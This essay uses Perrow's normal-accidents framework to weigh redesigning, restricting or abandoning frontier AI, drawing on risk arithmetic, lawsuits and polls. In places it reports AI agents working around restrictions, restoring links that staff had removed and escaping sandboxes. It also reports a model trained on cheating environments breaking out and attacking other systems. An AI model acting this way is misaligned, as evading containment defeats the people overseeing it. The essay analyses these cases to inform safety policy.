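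Evidence that agents search in this way now comes from real systems as well as thought experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal effects on the outside world. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board soon after the company wiped the old one, restoring a link that staff had removed.

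Perrow's systems also contained people, who have goals of their own. Pilots, operators and managers all find ways around rules that get in their way. But a company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent, which work without rest and may share what they find. Most agents do not look for ways around rules most of the time, and the danger is greatest when a task is very hard or impossible by permitted means.

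Owners and users restore links too, usually because the separation slows them down or costs them money. Perrow's example is the separation of commercial and investment banking, which American law imposed in 1933 and Congress ended in 1999. Perrow wrote that the risky and highly profitable investment business then prevailed over the safer, long-term business in firms that did both.

He did not blame the 2008 financial crisis on this change alone. Firms were making so much money that they ignored years of warnings, and the system's complexity made fraud easier. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, both central to the crisis, were investment banks of a kind that the old law would have allowed. The banking case is therefore stronger evidence that profitable links return than that this link caused the crisis.

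AI users face the same temptation on a smaller scale, and they can act on it without waiting for a legislature to change a law. A programmer who tires of permission prompts can turn them off in a moment, and a company that gives an agent broader access often gets its work done sooner.

A company can also leave every safeguard in place and use the added safety to take more risks. Maas calls this risk homeostasis, people's tendency to accept more danger when they feel better protected. It closely resembles Sagan's overcompensation. A company that responds to a better sandbox by running many more agents may have as many incidents as before.

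Heavier use does not always cancel the benefit of a safeguard. When Anthropic replaced most of its coding agent's permission prompts with an AI classifier, users could work faster and each dangerous command became less likely to run. Whether total harm falls depends on how much more people then ask the agent to do. A company would therefore do better to limit the total number of incidents than the rate per run.

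### Keeping the links cut

Developers can train models to stop when they reach a barrier. Some experimental evidence suggests that training matters a great deal. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its task. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic also found that training aimed at good behavior can substantially reduce cheating.

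This shows that faulty training can produce agents that attack barriers, so removing the faults should make such agents less common. It does not show that well-trained models will always stop. In these tests, another model simulated the effects of every action, and Anthropic says cheating during training is not the only cause of such behavior. Newer Claude models use openings in deliberately weakened sandboxes much less often than Mythos 5 did, but they still use some.

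Training does not prevent owners from restoring access, but governments can set limits on access in law. The legal separation of commercial and investment banking in the United States lasted 66 years, even though banks stood to profit from ending it, which suggests that a law can withstand commercial pressure for a long time. Congress eventually repealed it, which shows that a later legislature can undo such a law, perhaps after people have forgotten the disaster that led to it.

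Laws can also affect how tightly an industry is organized without prohibiting anything. In the same essay, Perrow compares two nineteenth-century textile regions. Massachusetts law favored the accumulation of capital, and Boston's investors built huge, integrated mills. Pennsylvania favored spending on public services, and an equally large industry of small independent firms grew up around Philadelphia. When a firm failed, its workers moved to another nearby. Both regions prospered until late in the century, so the looser structure did not prevent Philadelphia from competing. A government might encourage looser coupling in AI by making companies pay for the accidents their agents cause, as Perrow proposed for risky systems in general. All the evidence that this would work comes from other industries.

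The most reliable limits do not depend on the model's cooperation. An agent cannot use a password that is not in its sandbox, however it was trained. Anthropic's default ban on internet access and its checks before each run follow the same principle. The evidence for such limits is encouraging but mixed. Anthropic's review of recent tests found no breakouts from its own sandboxes, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed one.

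Good training and good barriers should work well together, because a fault in a training environment is mostly unrelated to a mistake in a network setting. But the two layers can still fail from the same cause. In Anthropic's July incidents, one misunderstanding affected both the network settings and the instructions to the models.

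## The case for redesign over abandonment, premise by premise

The argument for redesigning frontier AI instead of abandoning it has five premises:

1. Frontier AI is in the dangerous quadrant.
2. Decoupling and simplification can move it out.
3. It will stay out.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable, given the worst harm the technology could do.
5. Redesign costs less than giving the technology up.

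Agents with live access to other systems can be in the dangerous quadrant, while models that only answer questions are not. Sandboxes, limited permissions and a few well-chosen checkpoints loosen the coupling of many agents, although the models inside them remain hard to understand. These gains are less certain to last, because agents sometimes find ways around the restrictions, owners restore access, and companies respond to the added safety by running more agents.

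Even a complete and lasting redesign would leave some risk, so the argument also needs its last two premises, which engineering alone cannot settle.

### The chance of an accident and its size

Perrow judged how prone a system was to accidents separately from how much harm it could do. The chance of an accident builds up over the years, just as it does over many runs of an agent. When the yearly chance changes, the chance of avoiding an accident over the whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding one in each year. The rates in the table are illustrative because nobody knows the true rate for frontier AI.

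| Yearly chance of a serious accident | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 39% |
| 0.1%, constant | 5% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 9% |
| 0.1% at first, rising by a tenth each year | 70% |

If a redesign made accidents ten times rarer and the rate then stayed constant, the chance of an accident within 50 years would fall from 39 to 5 percent. But the trend can matter more than the starting point. In the last row, the yearly chance rises above 10 percent by the end of the period. The risk from frontier AI could rise in the same way if its capabilities and use grow faster than its safeguards improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the difference between what AI can do and what people can control the "capability-control gap". It cautions that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not prove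 control is already inadequate.

Whether 5 percent is tolerable depends on whether the harm has a limit. If the worst accident is an outage costing $20 billion, a 5 percent chance over 50 years is an expected loss of $1 billion, or $20 million a year. A society can insure against that, compensate the victims and learn from the accident. If the worst accident is human extinction, nobody is left to do any of this. With about 8 billion people alive, a yearly chance of 0.1 percent means 8 million expected deaths a year. That excludes future generations, whose safety was one of Perrow's main concerns.

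Experience is also a poor way to confirm that such a rate is low. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of an accident is below 0.1 percent, an observer would need about 3,000 years without one. In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50 percent or more, which is at least about 3.4 percent a year. No such accident happened in the United States, but if the true chance was 50 percent, that outcome was as likely as not.

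*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three outcomes from which humanity could not recover: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. Even an enormous disaster can be recoverable, so evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not by itself show that it could cause any of these. In a typical route to extinction, a failure would have to spread widely, people would have to fail to stop it, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover.

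Suppose a serious accident has a 1 percent chance each year, and each of those three further steps follows one time in ten. The yearly chance of extinction is then 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years. This assumes that the steps are independent. If one cause could block both intervention and recovery, such as an attack on communications that both depend on, the chance would be much higher.

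For a similar reason, Perrow thought catastrophes were hard to produce. In *Accidents, Normal* he points out that the Flixborough plant exploded on a Saturday, when few workers were there and most of the townspeople were away shopping. When the Vaiont dam in Italy failed without warning, 3,000 people died, but only a few died at the Grand Teton dam in the United States, where people had a few hours' warning. Such luck gives less protection against an agent pursuing a goal, because the agent may be able to wait or try again.

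### Which measures limit the worst case

Many of the proposed measures limit harm only while they work, so an owner who wants to reduce catastrophic potential has to consider what would happen if those measures failed.

| Measure | Effect on the worst harm | If the measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or limited permissions | Limits what one run can reach | The limit disappears |
| Rate limit shared by all agents | Caps the number of actions before people respond | The cap disappears |
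| Human checkpoint | Stops irreversible acts that reviewers recognize as dangerous | The act goes ahead |
| Model without tools | Leaves action to people | Somebody can add tools, or act on harmful advice |
| Narrow model | Leaves out dangerous abilities | The abilities are still absent |
| Backups, and services that can run without AI | Reduce what the victims lose | The harm returns to its former size |

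The narrow model comes closest to Kletz's principle that what you don't have can't leak. Kroll and colleagues also prefer designing a hazard out to controlling it, and say AI research pays too little attention to this approach. But a narrow model protects people only if its developer has left out the dangerous abilities, since a model built solely to design molecules could still design a poison.

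The last row concerns the victims instead of the AI system. According to a summary by the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network, Perrow argued in his book *The Next Catastrophe* that organizations cannot prevent every disaster and should therefore make the targets smaller. A hospital that can work for a week without its AI provider is a smaller target. Dulac and colleagues make the related point that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink.

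Together, these measures could limit the harm from many accidents. For example, a coding agent that works on a sandboxed copy of a shop's software can do little harm even if it behaves badly, provided the sandbox holds and somebody checks the result. Limiting the harm from highly capable general models that help to build their successors is much harder, because most of the limits depend on barriers that such models might learn to defeat. The remaining risk may therefore be acceptable for the coding agent but not for the general models, even if the chance of an accident is the same.

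### The case for stopping

Perrow's own test supports stopping wherever the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can redesign the system. After Fukushima, Perrow (2011) wrote that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist" because no amount of effort can make them safe. Advocates of stopping can argue that frontier AI fits this description better than nuclear power did. Physicists could calculate how much heat a reactor's fuel would give off after a shutdown, but nobody can fully explain why a model chooses an action. Officials also improved air traffic control by learning from fatal collisions, which would be impossible after an accident that killed everyone.

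Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this position furthest in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports their argument that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They want an immediate halt to its development. The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky would count only an effective international treaty as success, and that he considers tests and interpretability research meaningless without one. He would presumably reject better sandboxes for the same reason.

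Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that their extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that they offer mainly thought experiments. This is a good objection to their certainty. OpenAI's agents showed that a developer can temporarily lose control of its models, but the incident is not evidence that people could never regain control. The case for stopping doesn't need certainty, though, because even a small chance of extinction is a serious reason to stop. The lack of direct evidence doesn't show that the chance is small enough to justify continuing.

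The Statement on Superintelligence, launched by the Future of Life Institute on October 22, 2025, asks for less than Yudkowsky does (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, developers would have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable before they build the system.

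The institute also published a poll of Americans (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), in which 64 percent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because people can reject unregulated development without opposing superintelligence. The 64 percent figure is better evidence for the statement.

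On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), the plaintiffs say the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm because they do not understand their own systems well enough.

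They also cite a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Perrow observed that insurers used to promote safe practices because they had to pay for accidents, and he worried about owners who leave the public to bear the cost. If nobody can insure the worst case, the public bears most of its cost and the owners have less reason to prevent it.

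The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Spread evenly over 50 years, this would be about 0.6 percent a year, six times the lower rate in the earlier table. But the figure is poor evidence of the actual risk, because it is a personal judgement and "really, really badly" could include misuse and recoverable disasters as well as extinction. It still makes it harder for Anthropic to tell the public that the risk is acceptable.

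Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful:

- AI systems that recursively improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

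A redesign could in principle satisfy the last three complaints, but the first two concern activities the plaintiffs want stopped. The case is therefore partly a demand for redesign, though the order they seek would halt new models altogether. No court had ruled on it by November 13. The companies also face a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development, so a joint decision to stop might also create legal problems.

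### The case for redesign

Dulac and colleagues, among them the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, reply to Perrow that safety always involves a trade-off. An organization that put safety before everything else would never launch a spacecraft or fly an airliner. If the owners of high-risk systems had to resolve every uncertainty before using them, most would have to shut down, and society would lose important functions. Dulac and colleagues conclude that giving up some performance can usually reduce risk to an acceptable level.

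They borrow the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for the question of how much risk is acceptable. Scientists can inform the answer but cannot supply it, because it depends on moral and political judgements. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the possibility of an accident settles the question. It also means AI developers have no special authority to declare the remaining risk acceptable, especially when most of the people at risk have not agreed to it, unlike the astronauts who knew the Space Shuttle was dangerous and chose to fly.

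The benefits of AI are the main reason to accept some risk. Suppose frontier AI would bring a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, five years sooner than researchers could find it otherwise. Giving up the technology would then result in 3 million more deaths. Over the same five years, a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction amounts to 40 million expected deaths, and a 0.001 percent chance amounts to 400,000. The benefit outweighs the risk only if the yearly chance is below about 0.0075 percent, or 1 in 13,000. More cures would raise that threshold, and counting future generations among the victims would lower it. If the worst case were bounded, much smaller benefits could justify the risk.

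Advocates of redesign can count a benefit as lost through abandonment only if safer alternatives would not provide it. If a specialized tool could find the same cure, abandoning frontier AI would not mean losing those 3 million lives. Many signers of the Statement on Superintelligence favor controllable tools for medicine, energy and education for this reason. Nobody knows how much of the benefit such tools could provide, and Perrow's 1984 scheme depends heavily on such estimates.

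Bianchi and colleagues write that "abandoning AI is not an option" because hopes for a better future usually involve better AI. They also say that AI is "too entangled with future economic developments" to stop. Neither remark is much of an argument. People had great hopes for nuclear power too, and an economy can still change course before a future development arrives. Bianchi and colleagues also expected no fatal risks soon from the systems they were writing about. If the worst case is that mild, Perrow's scheme doesn't call for abandonment.

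Their conclusion needs a better defence, and there are two. One is that hospitals, banks and software companies already depend on AI, so switching it off suddenly could itself cause a disaster. This is a good reason to keep existing models running while people find substitutes, but it does not justify building more powerful ones.

The better defence is that one country cannot make the others abandon AI. Perrow considered a similar objection about genetic engineering in 1984, when American companies feared losing to Japan if they accepted stricter safety rules. He answered that the public would get the same benefits whichever country's companies sold the products. His answer holds for the benefits of AI but not for its dangers, since an agent running in one country can attack computers in another. A halt in one country, like a pause at one company, might therefore increase the total risk.

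Redesign has the same weakness, however. A company that accepts slower or less capable agents for safety can also lose to a competitor that does not. Competition is therefore a reason to coordinate internationally, whether the aim is to stop or to redesign. It is a reason to prefer redesign only if countries would agree to safer designs more readily than to a halt. That seems likely because they would give up less, although a halt to large training runs might be easier to verify.

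### Restriction as a middle course

*Normal Accidents* ends by recommending that we abandon some systems, redesign others "regardless of short-run costs", and regulate others, even if imperfectly. Perrow made these recommendations for different technologies, but frontier AI has such varied uses that all three could apply to it. Governments could treat it as one of the systems Perrow wanted to restrict by prohibiting the most dangerous capabilities and uses and requiring safer designs for the rest.

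Giving up only the most dangerous uses of AI could remove much of the risk while preserving most of the benefits. If a tenth of AI's uses accounted for nine tenths of a 1 percent yearly risk, giving up those uses would reduce the risk to 0.1 percent. Recursive self-improvement is a strong candidate for restriction, because it could make models more capable faster than people can test them. An agent that controls a power grid without human approval is also a strong candidate, but a sandboxed agent that edits a shop's website is not.

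But the most dangerous uses may also be among the most valuable. AI companies would be reluctant to give up AI help with their own research, which METR considers the main source of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Restricting a capability can also be harder than restricting a use. A model that can find and repair software flaws can usually help somebody exploit them, so developers may not be able to remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. If they prohibit only the dangerous use, everyone still depends on permissions and monitors that can fail.

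Restriction could also leave so little of frontier AI that redesigning AI as a whole would mean abandoning frontier AI. Replacing all general-purpose models with narrow ones would have this effect, even if the companies went on selling AI. Taking away autonomy would keep the models but give up agents, which many customers now want most.

A redesign is better judged by what people can still do afterward. When the government separated air traffic, passengers still reached their destinations. A programmer who reviews a sandboxed agent's work still gets the software repaired, only a little later. But a customer who wanted an agent to book a hotel loses that service if the model can only recommend one.
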